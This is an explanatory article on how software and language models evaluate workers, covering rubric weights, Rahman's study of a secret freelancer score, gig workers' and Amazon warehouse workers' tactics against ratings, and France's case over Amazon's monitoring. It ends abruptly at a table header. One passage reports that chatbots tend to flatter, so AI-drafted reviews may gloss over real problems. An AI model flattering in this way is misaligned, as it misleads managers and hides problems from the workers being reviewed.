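# When AI systems evaluate human work: whose values get enforced

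## How software and language models come to judge work

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do work that managers once did, such as assigning tasks and monitoring, rating and disciplining workers. The idea first took hold in research on ride-hailing. The review essay *Algorithmic Management* recounts how Min Kyung Lee and colleagues described in 2015 the algorithms that Uber and Lyft used to assign and evaluate the work of drivers who were not traditional employees. Researchers have since studied similar systems in warehouses, factories, shops and call centres. The software does not have to use artificial intelligence. A program that counts calls per hour fits the definition, and so does a language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce its own) that reads a year of someone's emails and returns a grade.

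Any grade depends on some idea of what good work is. A supervisor who rates a clerk applies her own idea, adjusted to fit the company's forms. When software does the rating, the idea may come from the employer, the vendor, whoever wrote the instructions for a language model, or the texts and human preferences that shaped the model in training. People at the workplace may not be able to tell which of these it came from.

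### Direction, evaluation and discipline

The field's usual framework comes from *Algorithms at Work* (Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, 2020), a review of research across several disciplines. It uses three functions of managerial control from a 1979 book by Richard Edwards. Direction means specifying what people must do, in what order, how fast and how accurately. Evaluation means reviewing their work to correct mistakes, assess performance and identify those who fall short. Discipline means punishing and rewarding people so that they comply. *Algorithms at Work* attaches two mechanisms to each function and calls the set the "six Rs". Software directs by restricting and recommending, evaluates by recording and rating, and disciplines by replacing and rewarding.

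Employers evaluated people long before they had computers. On assembly lines, they recorded how often and how long workers performed a task, and how much time they spent away from it. In offices, they relied more on supervisors' observations and opinions, along with some metrics. Kellogg and colleagues argue that algorithmic systems differ from both by being more comprehensive, instantaneous, interactive and opaque. Cameras and sensors can record movement and speech, and software can scan email and chat as people write. A system is opaque when the people it scores, and sometimes their managers, cannot find out how it produces the scores.

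Human managers still have a role in the process. *Algorithmic Management* summarises the work of the sociologist Alex Wood, who distinguishes systems by how much room they leave for a person. In "conditional" systems, managers step in when the software prompts them to. In "high" systems, the software runs without needing them, and in "full" systems they cannot intervene at all. Wood places most known examples in the conditional group and treats ride-hailing as a rare "high" case. In most workplaces, then, what happens to a worker still depends a good deal on how a manager uses the score.

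### Inside a language-model evaluator

Older rating software mostly uses numbers, such as counts of minutes or parcels and customers' star ratings. But someone has to read a reply to an angry customer, a grant application or a piece of code before rating it, and until recently only people could do that. A language-model evaluator is a language model used to score, rank or comment on a person's work, and it reads the work directly.

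Someone at the employer or the vendor writes a rubric, which sets out the criteria and scale for the evaluation. It might ask for a mark from 1 to 5 for accuracy and another for tone, with descriptions of what a 1 and a 5 look like and perhaps a few marked sample replies. Ordinary software joins the rubric and the work into one block of text and passes it to the model. The model extends that text a small piece at a time, choosing each piece using probabilities it computes from all the text so far. The added text contains a comment, a number or both. Another program extracts the number and stores it, perhaps averaging it with several hundred others into a monthly figure. In a common variant, the model receives two pieces of work and picks the better one, and the software builds a ranking from many such comparisons.

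The model produces a mark that its training makes likely given the rubric and the work, rather than looking up a correct one. Training usually has two stages. The model first learns from a very large body of text, including many examples of people praising and criticising each other's work. Developers then adjust it towards the kinds of answer that human raters, or other models, preferred. Training has little influence on the mark when the criterion is specific, such as whether a reply quotes the order number, but it determines nearly all of the judgement when the criterion is whether the reply is "professional".

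Companies already sell software that evaluates people's work. Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade magazine, describes Talent Signal, a system from the payroll company Rippling that assesses a new employee's first 90 days. It analyses tasks such as handling customer queries or writing code, takes their complexity into account, and labels the person "high potential", "typical" or "pay attention". The manager can respond with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Tailor Brands, an online branding company, leaves feedback to managers. According to the workplace magazine Reworked, AI analyses the company's customer-support conversations, and managers typically review an employee's highest- and lowest-scoring tickets before giving feedback. The scores therefore determine which tickets managers read, and they may never see a bad mistake in a ticket that scored in the middle of the range.

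### Where values enter

The earliest choice is what to record. A system that works from support tickets and code gives no credit for an afternoon spent helping a colleague, because neither records it. Records can also include information that should not affect a judgement of work. The survey report *3 in 5 managers use AI to decide who gets laid off*, which the CV-template company ResumeTemplates.com commissioned in July 2026, found that 31% of managers who use AI in layoff decisions have it consider sick days or medical leave, and 14% have it consider age. Those managers' choice of inputs reflects something about what they value in an employee, even before scoring begins.

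The next step is the rubric, which requires an employer to know what it wants. Nora Jenkins Townson, whose firm runs human resources for technology companies, told Carrier Management that review tools work well only where a company already has a solid definition of success, both overall and for each job. An employer that buys a tool without defining success still gets scores, but they reflect the vendor's default criteria or the model's leanings.

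Those leanings are the hardest part to see. An implicit value judgement is a preference about what counts as good work that affects a score although nobody has stated or agreed to it. Some may come from a model's general training, and others from the employer's own files. In Bloomberg Law's *How to Use AI for Annual Job Reviews While Reducing Bias Risks* (2025), the employment lawyer Lauren Hicks warns that if a company's past reviews used gendered language or rated one race more harshly, a system that learns from them may repeat the pattern more consistently than a human would. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, adds that software may fail to set aside an unfair comment that a sensible manager could disregard. Hicks and Scherer, both lawyers, describe a risk but don't estimate how large it is.

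A scale with three labels treats everyone rated "typical" as equal, while a hundred-point scale encourages managers to take a two-point difference seriously. Somebody also has to set the cut-off between "typical" and "pay attention" and decide the consequence, which can be anything from a friendly conversation to dismissal. Hicks points out that promotions, pay, bonuses and redundancies all draw on performance reviews, so a flaw in the review affects each of them.

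The weights in a rubric can decide which employee ranks higher. If an employer scores two employees for speed and care, Employee A might get 9 for speed and 5 for care, and Employee B might get 6 and 9. The employer then multiplies each score by its weight and adds the results.

| Weight on speed | Weight on care | A's total | B's total | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 6.9 | A |
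| 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 | 7.5 | B |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.2 | 8.1 | B |

Each person's work is the same in every row. A leads only when speed carries more than four-sevenths of the weight, about 0.57. Equal weights are not neutral either, since they put B ahead. If the pass mark is 7, B fails by a tenth of a point with the top row's weights, A fails with the bottom row's, and both pass with equal weights. No measurement can show which row is right, because that depends on whether the employer prefers fast work or careful work.

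The way a rater uses the scale can undo the weights. Suppose whoever marks care avoids extreme scores and gives A a 7 and B an 8, where a bolder rater would have given 5 and 9. Even with 0.7 of the weight on care, A now wins by 7.6 to 7.4. The policy still puts care first, but the narrow spread of marks removes most of care's influence on the result. Language models have rating habits of this kind too.

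A formula has weights that somebody can read and dispute. If an employer instead asks a language model for one overall mark that takes speed and care into account, there are no written weights. The model still trades speed against care in some proportion, which a patient tester could estimate by changing one feature of the work at a time. A supervisor used to make that trade, often without writing it down either, but a worker could argue with her. When the choice moves to a designer, a vendor or a model, it becomes displaced discretion, meaning that the judgement is still made, but outside the control of the people who used to make it.

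### How many employers do this

*Algorithmic management in the workplace*, an OECD working paper by Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu published in February 2025, provides the first representative figures covering several countries. It draws on a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States about 15 uses of software. Four of these uses count as evaluation: setting targets, rewarding good performance, sanctioning poor performance and keeping a leaderboard. According to the OECD policy brief on the results, about 90% of US firms have tools for evaluating workers, compared with 11% in Japan and an average of 35% in the four European countries, which range from 27% in Italy to 40% in France. Across all six countries, more firms use software to reward good performance (23%) than to sanction poor performance (14%).

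The definition is broad enough to include a simple leaderboard, and the brief attributes the high overall rates to that breadth. The figures do not show how many firms use language models. The brief belongs to a research programme supported by the German labour ministry, and it names no other funder. Its most telling result may be that 60% of managers who use such tools think their own decisions have improved, yet 27% say they cannot follow the logic of the software's decisions or recommendations, and 28% say it is unclear who is accountable when a decision turns out wrong.

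The 2026 evidence on language models in performance reviews is thinner, and much of it comes from companies with something to sell. TechRadar's *Your boss might be using AI to write your performance review*, from October 2026, reports a survey of 1,000 managers by the company Headway, in which 33% had used AI to write feedback or prepare a review. A similar survey a year earlier found 41%, but it asked about drafting or revising a review, so the two figures do not establish the fall that TechRadar describes. HCAMag's *Should managers be using AI for difficult conversations?* reports a July 2026 survey of 399 managers by The Predictive Index, which sells behavioural assessments to employers. In that survey, 44% admitted entering employees' names or performance details into public AI tools, and only 45% of organisations had a formal written AI policy. Together, these results suggest that some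 managers use language models to evaluate staff without their employer having chosen this.

Human-resources departments report less use of AI than managers do. SHRM, the US association for the profession, surveyed its own research panel in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. It found that 39% of organisations used AI in their HR functions. Recruiting was the most common use, at 27%, and performance management was not among the top four. SHRM sells AI training, so it has no obvious reason to understate demand. Managers probably report more use because they can use a chatbot without the HR department's permission.

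### Drafting a review and assigning a score

"Using AI in a performance review" can mean tidying a paragraph or choosing who gets promoted, and surveys often don't distinguish between the two. *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (Axios, 2025) cautions that the managers in one such survey might only have used AI to organise data for reviews.

According to Carrier Management, the US bank JPMorgan Chase lets supervisors use an internal chatbot to help write their reviews but forbids them to use AI tools to assign performance scores or make pay or promotion decisions. The bank warns in its guidelines that the technology is "not a substitute for human judgment". Under this rule, an employee who gets a poor score can ask the person who chose it to explain why.

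The rule still lets a chatbot write the text of the review, which also contains judgements. A draft includes some incidents, omits others and sets a tone, and the supervisor then chooses a score with that draft on the screen. The same article cites experiments in which people with AI tools handed over much of the analysis and relied less on their own judgement. It also notes that chatbots tend to flatter, so a draft may gloss over a real problem. David Walton, a lawyer who advises employers, offers a partial remedy in Bloomberg Law. He says managers should write first and use AI to improve the text, rather than feed in notes and take back a finished review. Writing first protects the manager's opinion better than a ban on machine-made scores does by itself, but an employer would find it much harder to check.

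There is a serious case for giving software a larger role in judging work. Benjamin Levick, who leads AI and operations at the corporate-card company Ramp, told Carrier Management that he would feel bad if an AI read all his work and just assigned a grade. He would probably also feel bad if a manager with a few hours to spare based the review on the 2% of his work they could get through. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, says bosses have biases and faulty memories and rely too much on recent events. He thinks AI can often be more objective, but he also expects employees to discount praise they suspect their boss did not write. His point about objectivity holds best for memory and coverage, since a system that has reviewed all of the work can still give speed a heavy weight, such as 0.7.

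Some managers have gone well beyond the limit JPMorgan set. In *3 in 5 managers use AI to decide who gets laid off*, 43% of respondents at least occasionally let AI make a layoff decision with no human review. The survey covered 1,000 US managers at companies with more than 500 employees and included only those who already used AI in decisions about their staff, so the share among managers in general is probably a good deal lower. Of respondents who were very confident in the AI's layoff decisions, 80% let it decide without review at least occasionally, compared with 3% of those with no confidence. Yet 58% of all respondents could not confirm that their company had tested the AI for bias.

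## Freelancers rated by a formula they could not see

The managers who let software choose layoffs could have stepped in, but freelancers on online platforms usually have no manager. A client hires them through a website and rates them when the project ends. The platform's software then turns the ratings into a score that affects which clients see them next. According to Wang's *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (2026), Upwork tells freelancers that its Job Success Score influences their place in search results and their chances of winning projects. Wang also cites a 2019 study in which Alex Wood and colleagues found that such systems steered work away from lower-rated freelancers, in some cases threatening their livelihoods.

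Hatim Rahman's *The Invisible Cage* (2021) examines what happened when an online labour platform stopped letting freelancers see how it rated them. Rahman, who teaches management at Northwestern University, collected interviews and archival records for more than three years and registered on the site himself. His doctoral thesis, *Invisible cages* (2019), describes its setting as one of the largest online labour markets in the world.

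### From five stars to a secret score

In a summary for the Marxist Sociology Blog, *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (2021), Rahman explains that nearly every freelancer had close to five stars under the platform's first rating system, which was easy to game. Clients comparing freelancers learned almost nothing from the stars, and the platform's software could not use them to suggest good matches. The company introduced a new, secret formula that would distinguish freelancers from one another.

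After finishing a project, some freelancers saw their score rise, some saw it fall although they could find nothing wrong with the project, and some saw no change. Even the most successful could not work out why. One of them compared the score to a class grade with unknown criteria and asked, "how are you supposed to improve?" Freelancers who thought they had reverse-engineered the formula found that it had changed, or that it seemed to work differently for someone else. The platform offered no appeal or further information.

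Rahman's thesis describes how people who joined the site unwittingly gave it full permission to use algorithms they could not inspect. His 2024 book calls its platform TalentFinder. An extract in Fast Company Middle East, *Algorithms control workers. Here is one example how*, quotes the terms of service, which say that the company "merely" makes the site available and that clients and freelancers must judge each other's suitability. But in practice, Rahman writes, TalentFinder's algorithms controlled who was visible to whom. In a 2024 post on the blog The Page 99 Test, he adds that the terms let the company make further changes in its own favour. The company therefore set the standard and could change it without asking the people it applied to.

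### Kinds of opacity

A scoring system can be opaque for several reasons, which call for different remedies. *Expanding the Locus of Resistance* (Cameron and Rahman, 2022) quotes a list by the sociologist Angèle Christin: corporate secrecy, technical illiteracy, unintelligibility and size. Secrecy means the company could explain the score but won't. Technical illiteracy means the people affected lack the training to read the code, even though it may be open to anyone. A system is unintelligible when even its builders cannot explain how it reaches its results, which is common with software that learns its own rules from data. Size is a problem when a system has so many parts that nobody can follow the whole.

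Rahman's freelancers mainly faced secrecy, because the company chose to withhold its rating criteria and could have released them at any time. Publishing a formula ends the secrecy but does little about the other reasons a rating can be hard to understand. An employer that uses a language model to evaluate work can publish the whole rubric and still be unable to explain why someone got a 3.

### How an unknown rule can reach further than a known one

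Rahman defines an invisible cage as a form of control in which people cannot predict the criteria for success or changes to them. The name plays on the "iron cage", Max Weber's image of life under rational, bureaucratic rules. Those rules are rigid, but people living under them can usually find out what they are.

Suppose a platform publishes a rule that designers must answer messages within a day and keep an average of 4.5 stars. A designer who answers within six hours and has 4.7 stars knows she has done enough. She can turn down a dull project, argue with a client about scope or take August off, because none of that counts. If the platform marks her down, she can check whether she answered a message late, and if she didn't, she has grounds for a complaint.

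Now suppose the platform hides the rule. Response time may count, but so may declining invitations, taking a month off or leaving a contract open too long, so she has a reason to be careful about all of them. Then her score drops after a project on which she raised her price, took on a new client and delivered a day late. She can't tell from one result which of these caused the drop, and more results won't help much if the company changes the formula in the meantime. To test an explanation properly, she would have to do something that might lower her score and reduce her income. If she settles on the wrong explanation, nobody will correct her. Rahman's thesis calls this "superstitious reactivity", because people could never verify whether their actions had contributed to their success.

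Rahman points out that platforms class their workers as independent contractors and so cannot legally dictate their schedules or behaviour. TalentFinder's terms gave freelancers the sole right to decide the time, place and manner of their work. A secret score suits such a company because it lets the company put pressure on all of those choices without giving orders.

A hidden formula puts broad pressure on workers but gives them little direction. A published rule can get people to do one particular thing, and it gives them something definite to resist, as warehouse workers can resist a known hourly rate. The freelancers felt controlled but could not align their work with criteria they could not identify, so hiding the formula made it harder for them to provide what the platform valued.

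### Experimenting, holding back and leaving

Some freelancers experimented with ways to raise their scores, and others cut back their activity on the platform. Being a high or low performer explained only part of the difference. Rahman found that their reactions also depended on how much they relied on the platform for work and whether their score had already fallen.

Gaskell's *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work*, a blog summary of the study, reports that the freelancers most afraid of an inexplicable fall in their scores were those who had been through one and needed the income. After an unexplained fall, a freelancer learns that careful work is no protection, while one whose score has only risen has little reason to question it. Dependence on the platform then limits how she can respond. Freelancers who relied on it and had seen their scores drop tried, for example, to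 persuade clients to deal with them elsewhere, which could get their accounts suspended. Those who did not rely on it looked for other gig work, but no other platform gave them the same access to clients.

Interviews and observation on one site can reveal such reactions but not how common they are. Other research suggests that at least the anxiety is not unique to this platform. Researchers quoted in the University of Bristol's *New international research reveals majority of gig economy workers feel under threat* also found rating algorithms opaque and unstable. They describe a growing "reputational insecurity", in which one bad rating from an unfair client could leave someone unable to earn a living.

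Bellesia (2023) objects in *Algorithms and their Affordances* that researchers have focused on harm and underplayed what workers can still do. On this reading, freelancers who experiment with an opaque score exercise some agency. That seems right, but doing so can cost them money. In a post about the research for the Journal of Management Studies, freelancers report accepting lower pay in exchange for good reviews.

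### Does secrecy stop gaming?

The platform had some reason to hide its formula, because once people know what earns a high score, some of them will find ways to get it without doing the work. Rahman gives the examples of online sellers who pay customers for positive reviews and YouTube creators who pay to inflate their viewer counts. In unSILOed Podcast's *Episode 511*, he adds that companies have probably favoured opacity because it limits their exposure to lawsuits as well as to gaming.

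Cameron and Rahman give evidence of what people do when they know roughly how a rating works. Lindsey Cameron, of the Wharton School, spent three years driving for and riding with a ride-hailing company, which the paper calls RideHail, and interviewed 63 drivers, many more than once. Rahman worked and hired on the freelance platform FindWork, interviewed 59 freelancers and 18 customers, and obtained 200 anonymised records of messages between the two groups. Customers on both platforms gave one to five stars. FindWork averaged six marks for each project and displayed an overall rating covering the past six months, while RideHail based a driver's rating on the last 500 rides.

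Workers on both platforms thought the ratings mattered a great deal but measured their performance badly. They started trying to protect themselves before a job began.

| Stage | Freelancers on FindWork | Drivers on RideHail |
|---|---|---|
| Before the task | Ask for a promise of five stars, sometimes in return for a low bid | Phone to test the passenger's mood, then cancel or talk the passenger into cancelling |
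| During the task | Split one project into several contracts, hold back files, or cancel and refund | End the trip early so that the passenger cannot leave a rating |
| After the task | File a dispute | Give the passenger a low rating first, or file a dispute |

Workers had the most room to resist before work began, when the customer knew little about them and could not yet rate them. Once work began, the customer was watching, so any tactic needed the customer's cooperation or inattention. Afterwards, only the company could change the result, and workers saw disputes as a last resort. Disputes occasionally worked for drivers who had their own evidence. One driver used dashcam footage to refute a passenger's refund request and got his money back.

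A freelancer who knows the rating formula can raise her score by splitting a project. With one five-star project and one three-star project, she averages 4.0. If she persuades the happy client to divide the same work into four contracts, she has four fives and a three, and her average rises to 4.6. The trick depends on knowing that the software treats every contract as a new project, so keeping the formula secret might well have prevented it.

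Most of the other tactics do not depend on the formula. One freelancer, who needed to know only that stars mattered, told a client he required "a promise of 5 stars and a nice review" before starting. Another, after a client threatened him with a bad rating, refunded part of the fee and withheld the source code of an unfinished app until she gave him a perfect rating. These bargains work because clients have little stake in the ratings they leave and because, as far as the researchers could tell, the company did not act on messages sent through its system. In Kellogg Insight's *How Gig Workers Push Back Against Their "Digital Boss"* (2022), Rahman says that handing control to people with no stake in the platform will always leave gaps. A hidden formula might rely on evidence that is harder to fake, such as whether clients come back, but a company could disclose this and keep most of the benefit.

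A formula can also spread scores out without ranking people correctly. Adding a random number to each freelancer's stars, for example, would separate them very well. Nobody outside Rahman's platform could check whether the new scores identified better work, and people marked down after trouble-free projects had good reason to doubt it. The secrecy also hurt the company, which earned nothing when freelancers took clients off the site and risked losing users altogether.

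Secrecy therefore seems to prevent some gaming but badly hurt honest workers, who lose the information they need to improve. A company can also withhold less information. EU rules described by Wang require platforms to explain their main ranking parameters but let them withhold details that would allow manipulation. Rahman does not argue for full disclosure either, and says that finding the right level of transparency will take experimentation.

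### How platforms see resistance

Cameron and Rahman could not see inside either company, so they could not tell whether anyone there knew about the tactics. *Algorithmic management and worker agency* (Dasgupta, Carbery and colleagues, 2026) draws on 37 interviews with 17 current and former managers, who between them had worked for ten food and grocery delivery platforms. Couriers do different work from freelance designers, and managers may flatter their employers, but the interviews are still useful because such companies rarely talk to outside researchers.

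The managers often discovered a tactic by luck, a week or two late, when something odd appeared in the data. They then had to decide whether it was gaming, fraud or a protest. Their response depended on the company's priorities. One manager recalled that in 2015 and 2016 his company knew about a lot of fraud and nobody cared, because the business was growing. Later, the platforms set up specialist teams and closed loopholes one at a time. When couriers rejected orders to push up the fee, one company capped it at £45. When some couriers marked orders as delivered and kept the food, the company introduced a two-digit handover code, which cut the problem from about 2% of orders to about 0.2%.

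These fixes applied to every courier, including those who had never broken a rule. Dasgupta and colleagues conclude that people who exploit gaps in a system end up testing and debugging it for the company without pay, and that each round of fixes may leave less room for manoeuvre. Rahman's platform seems to have followed a similar cycle. After freelancers and clients had made the old star ratings meaningless, the platform replaced them with a rating whose criteria nobody could see.

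Strikes cost the companies little, and one manager dismissed the losses from a stoppage before Valentine's Day as "peanuts". But managers worried about how strikes would affect investors and the company's reputation, and they could not fix a strike by changing the software. Some companies opened talks with couriers or their unions, but no manager described doing this in response to a faked location.

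## Warehouse workers and the measured work rate

Amazon warehouse workers are on the same floor as their managers, whereas couriers and freelancers rarely meet anyone from the company whose software rates them. The warehouse software measures people's work every few seconds. The main measure is the number of items a worker handles in an hour, which workers call their "rate". It is much plainer than the freelancers' secret score, and many workers can watch it change on a screen at their workstation.

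*Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) describes how people live with that number. In September 2020, Cheon began reading three online communities run by Amazon warehouse workers, two on Reddit and one on Discord. Over two years she collected the 2,500 most-discussed posts from each and interviewed 16 members, for 81 minutes on average. The interviewees, none of them managers, worked at 16 warehouses in 12 US states, mostly as packers, pickers (who fetch items from shelves) or stowers (who put them there).

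Cheon had little direct access to the warehouses, so the study relies on what workers told her and each other. Many people she approached refused, and some suspected she worked for Amazon. Most who agreed were in their twenties, and all came from forums where workers swap advice about the system, so they probably knew more tricks than the average colleague. Their accounts are good evidence that a practice exists but poor evidence of how common it is.

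### How the software produces a rate

A worker starts a shift by scanning the barcode on her badge, which links her name to everything she does next. Every item, shelf and container has a barcode too. A stower scans each item and then the shelf where it will go. The software calculates the number of items per hour worked and measures the time between scans. Managers can follow the results on a laptop.

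According to posts in the forums, a newly hired picker has to fetch more than 200 items an hour, rising to 420 in peak seasons. That allows 18 seconds per item in normal times and under 9 at the peak. One interviewee said the 15-minute break counts as working time when the rate is calculated. To average 200 an hour over a four-hour stretch with one break, a picker therefore has to work at about 213. The same worker said managers treated even 99.6% of the target as underperformance unless they accepted an excuse.

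A second measure, "time off task", records gaps in scanning. Interviewees' estimates of how long a gap can last before the worker has to explain it ranged from two to five minutes. A manager can then clear the record or issue a warning. One interviewee said that more than two hours of recorded time off task meant "instant termination". Workers who miss their rate also risk discipline or dismissal.

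Managers therefore have considerable power over how a worker's numbers affect that worker. Cheon and Erickson class the warehouses as "conditional" systems in Alex Wood's sense, since managers still step in. When the software logged one worker's hour of labour as a break, the worker avoided trouble by being on good terms with management, and pointed out that others might not be so lucky. Another said that managers edit records to hide hours that would make their own figures look bad. Managers can excuse workers and correct records, but the hourly target is set elsewhere, and no one in the study describes a manager lowering it.

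### What a rate omits

The rate covers only four kinds of "direct" work: receiving, stowing, picking and packing. Restocking stations, clearing empty containers and training new colleagues count as "indirect" because they produce few or no scans. One interviewee who trains others said the computer records her as "doing nothing", so she enters a code by hand to explain the missing scans. The code protects her from a penalty but gives her no credit for teaching well. A picker who stops for two minutes to help a confused newcomer and enters no code loses six or seven items from her count.

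The work rate also counts every item equally, whatever its size. Suppose one picker handles chocolate bars at 10 seconds each, or 360 an hour, and another handles popcorn machines at 30 seconds each, or 120 an hour. If the target is 200 items an hour, only the first picker meets it, even though both worked the whole hour. One interviewee thought Amazon should reward people for handling large items and faulty ones that nobody can finish processing. Others complained that the metrics make no allowance for switching tasks or for emergencies. When a conveyor breaks down, the lost time can count against the workers waiting beside it.

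Safety does not enter the formula either. A picker who takes three extra seconds on every lift to protect her back drops from 200 items an hour to 171. An employer can measure injuries separately, but it then has to decide how many items an hour it will give up to prevent them, and an employer that bases its target on items alone has already set that number at zero.

### Meeting the number by other means

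Workers told Cheon about many "tricks", their word for ways to raise a rate. A picker whose route is too spread out logs out of the scanner and waits about five minutes until the software gives the route to someone else. When she logs back in, she will probably get a better one. A stower with ten copies of the same book scans a copy and the shelf ten times, then puts all ten away together, which the software records as ten very fast stows. In "virtual picking", a worker prints the barcodes of items and shelves and scans them in one place instead of walking to each location.

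Workers use other tricks to gain time. Some pickers open a menu on their screen before going to the toilet, because the software does not count time spent in the menu towards the gap since the last scan. Friends at neighbouring stations stow items for each other so that neither builds up time off task. People whose workstations have no chairs sit on cases of bottled water.

The tricks differ in whom they harm. Shelving ten books together saves effort and harms nobody if the stower has counted correctly. Logging out to avoid a bad route passes it to a colleague, whose rate then suffers. Cheon and Erickson think Amazon is unlikely to stop the tricks they report, because most of them serve its interest in high productivity. Their argument is persuasive when workers are just arranging their tasks sensibly, but less so for virtual picking, which removes the check that a worker is at the right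 shelf. Without that check, a high recorded rate is weaker evidence that the goods went where they should.

None of these practices changed the standard. A cleared time-off-task entry corrects one person's record, a trick improves one person's number, and a seat made of water bottles makes a shift more bearable. The tricks may even help keep the target in place, since a manager who sees most people reaching it has little reason to think it's too high. Cheon and Erickson found hardly any collective action. They suggest that measuring each person separately encourages individual solutions, and that Amazon's efforts to thwart unions may discourage workers from acting together.

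### Work games

Sociologists noticed this mixture of defiance and cooperation long before warehouses had scanners. In *Manufacturing Consent* (1979), Michael Burawoy described working in a factory that paid employees a bonus for exceeding their quota. The workers called this "making out". They improvised tools and sped up their machines to do it, and they cared about winning more than the extra money could explain. Burawoy got caught up in the game too, even though he believed it was furthering his own exploitation.

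Burawoy called workers' attempts to beat a quota work games. Workers invent these games themselves, and playing gives them some control over a dull job and the satisfaction of outwitting somebody. But while they play, they treat the quota as a target and do not ask whether it is fair, and their employer gets more output. Burawoy concluded that playing a game produces consent to its rules.

Cheon and Erickson apply this idea to the warehouse and divide resistance into three forms:

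- **Active consenting resistance** uses the system's own rules to get a good result, as in virtual picking or a toilet trip just short of the time limit.
- **Passive consenting resistance** breaks a workplace rule without anyone noticing, as when someone rests on a box but keeps up a high rate.
- **Non-consenting resistance** avoids the measured work altogether, for example by clocking in from elsewhere with a fake GPS app.

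The idea explains well why workers' many tricks leave the target unchanged, but "consent" fits Amazon less well. Burawoy's colleagues were trying to earn a bonus, and he argued that his factory ran on consent rather than fear. Amazon's workers are mostly trying to avoid being warned or fired, and the woman who described virtual picking said she used tricks because she was worried about her rate. Cheon and Erickson reply that workers can choose whether to use a trick and that their degree of consent varies. But a worker can freely choose to use a trick and still have no choice about the target that makes it necessary.

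### The French regulator's case against the measures

France's data protection regulator, CNIL, investigated Amazon France Logistique, which runs Amazon's large French warehouses, after press reports about its practices and complaints from employees. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) reports that in December 2023 the regulator fined the company €32 million over some of its measures of workers, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law.

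Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR* reports that Amazon declared 43 quality indicators based on data from the French scanners. CNIL ruled three indicators unlawful and also objected to how long Amazon kept its data. An appeal court later reversed much of that decision.

| What CNIL objected to | How CNIL described it | CNIL, 2023 | Appeal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
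| "Stow Machine Gun" | Flags an item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one | Unlawful | Lawful |
| "Idle time" | Flags a scanner inactive for ten minutes or more | Unlawful | Lawful |
| "Latency under ten minutes" | Flags a scanner inactive for one to ten minutes | Unlawful | Lawful |
| Data retention | Keeps every worker's data and indicators for 31 days | Unlawful | Unlawful |

Amazon's Stow Machine Gun indicator penalises workers for scanning items very quickly, although the workplace also demands speed. Amazon reasoned that people who scan that fast make more mistakes. The indicator could also catch someone who scans ten books in a burst and shelves them together, so a worker under pressure to raise one measure may be flagged by another.

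CNIL objected to the three indicators under the rule of "legitimate interest", which allows an employer to process personal data without consent only if its reasons outweigh the effect on the people concerned. CNIL accepted that Amazon needed precise monitoring for quality and safety, but found that the company already had plenty of real-time figures for those purposes and that the extra indicators were too intrusive. The speed indicator measured a stower's work to the second, and the two measures of inactivity could lead to employees having to justify even a very short interruption.

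CNIL based its objection to the 31 days on a separate rule, data minimisation, which limits personal data to what a stated purpose requires. It reasoned that a supervisor can use live data to decide who needs help, and that weekly totals are enough to assess or train someone. In setting the fine, it considered the several thousand people affected, the continuous pressure on them and the commercial advantage Amazon gained. The fine also covered lesser breaches, including poor security for surveillance video.

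CNIL accepted that Amazon's business constraints and high performance targets could justify a scanner system. It objected to how closely the company watched workers and how long it kept the results, but not to the work rate.

Amazon said it disagreed with the fine (Insurance Journal, 2024) and maintained that it measured idle time to investigate supply chain problems, not to control workers' every movement. Amazon nevertheless promised to switch off the Stow Machine Gun's speed signal and raise the idle-time threshold from 10 minutes to 30, according to SecurityWeek. That promise offered French warehouse workers more than any trick could, because it applied to everyone and nobody had to hide it. Amazon then appealed the fine (Reuters, *Amazon appeals $34.6 million fine by French regulator over staff monitoring*, 2024).

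On 23 December 2025, the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, found all three indicators lawful, upheld the finding of a breach over data retention and cut the fine to €15 million. PPC Land, a news site for the online advertising trade, quotes the ruling at length. The court held that the Stow Machine Gun did not pressure anyone to work at a particular speed, since it only flagged possible errors in one type of task. It considered the idle time indicator proportionate because it ignored pauses of under ten minutes and did not govern legal breaks.

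CNIL and the court disagreed partly about what the latency indicator measured. CNIL said it could register any interruption of between one and ten minutes, which would include most trips to the toilet. The court described a much less intrusive measure, which looked only at the periods just before and after scheduled breaks and would mainly pick up people who stopped early or came back late.

The French court approved the idle-time indicator partly because it did not count pauses of a few minutes. The ruling therefore gives less support to the system that US workers described to Cheon, in which they could have to explain a gap that short at any point in a shift.

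Amazon lost on data retention because it could not show why it needed to keep each indicator for the full 31 days, which the court called serious negligence. Amazon must still justify how long it stores a worker's figures. But the judgment removed the legal objection that had led Amazon to switch off the speed signal and allow 30 minutes of inactivity, so French law no longer clearly requires either change.

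## Managers who receive a score instead of making a judgement

Amazon's warehouse managers could excuse a worker who missed the hourly target, but the discretion to set that target had moved from supervisors to other people in the company. Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic management in a work context* that software can give management as a whole more control over workers while leaving individual managers with less power. They stress that employers choose this by deciding which tasks to hand to software and whether managers may ignore its recommendations.

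The judgements that software replaces are hard to study, because supervisors and skilled workers seldom write them down. One research team happened to be inside a company when software took over these judgements.

### Who knew the customer

Stella Pachidi, Hans Berends, Samer Faraj and Marleen Huysman spent two years studying the sales department of a large telecommunications company as data scientists introduced algorithms. The company's 100 account managers sold to other businesses and managed customers rather than staff. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Wrenching changes* (2020), the managers had spent years getting to know their customer contacts over lunches and at sporting events, and even kept track of the contacts' family lives.

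*Playing the Numbers Game* (Pachidi, Huysman and Berends, 2016) describes the account manager's job, based on 77 interviews and 85 hours of observation. An account manager for large customers looked after 15 to 20, while pairs of colleagues shared 250 to 300 smaller ones. They might learn through a visit or phone call that a customer was about to open a new office. They recorded the opportunity in the company's customer database, with an estimated value and a date. They also decided whom to contact each week and which products to bring up. When a customer showed interest, they passed the lead to a specialist, who prepared the offer.

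The data scientists instead looked for opportunities with models that used large sets of past data to predict what each customer would need. In *Make Way for the Algorithms* (2020), Pachidi and her co-authors describe what followed as a change in the "regime of knowing", meaning what is worth knowing, how people find it out and who has the authority to decide.

| | Before | After |
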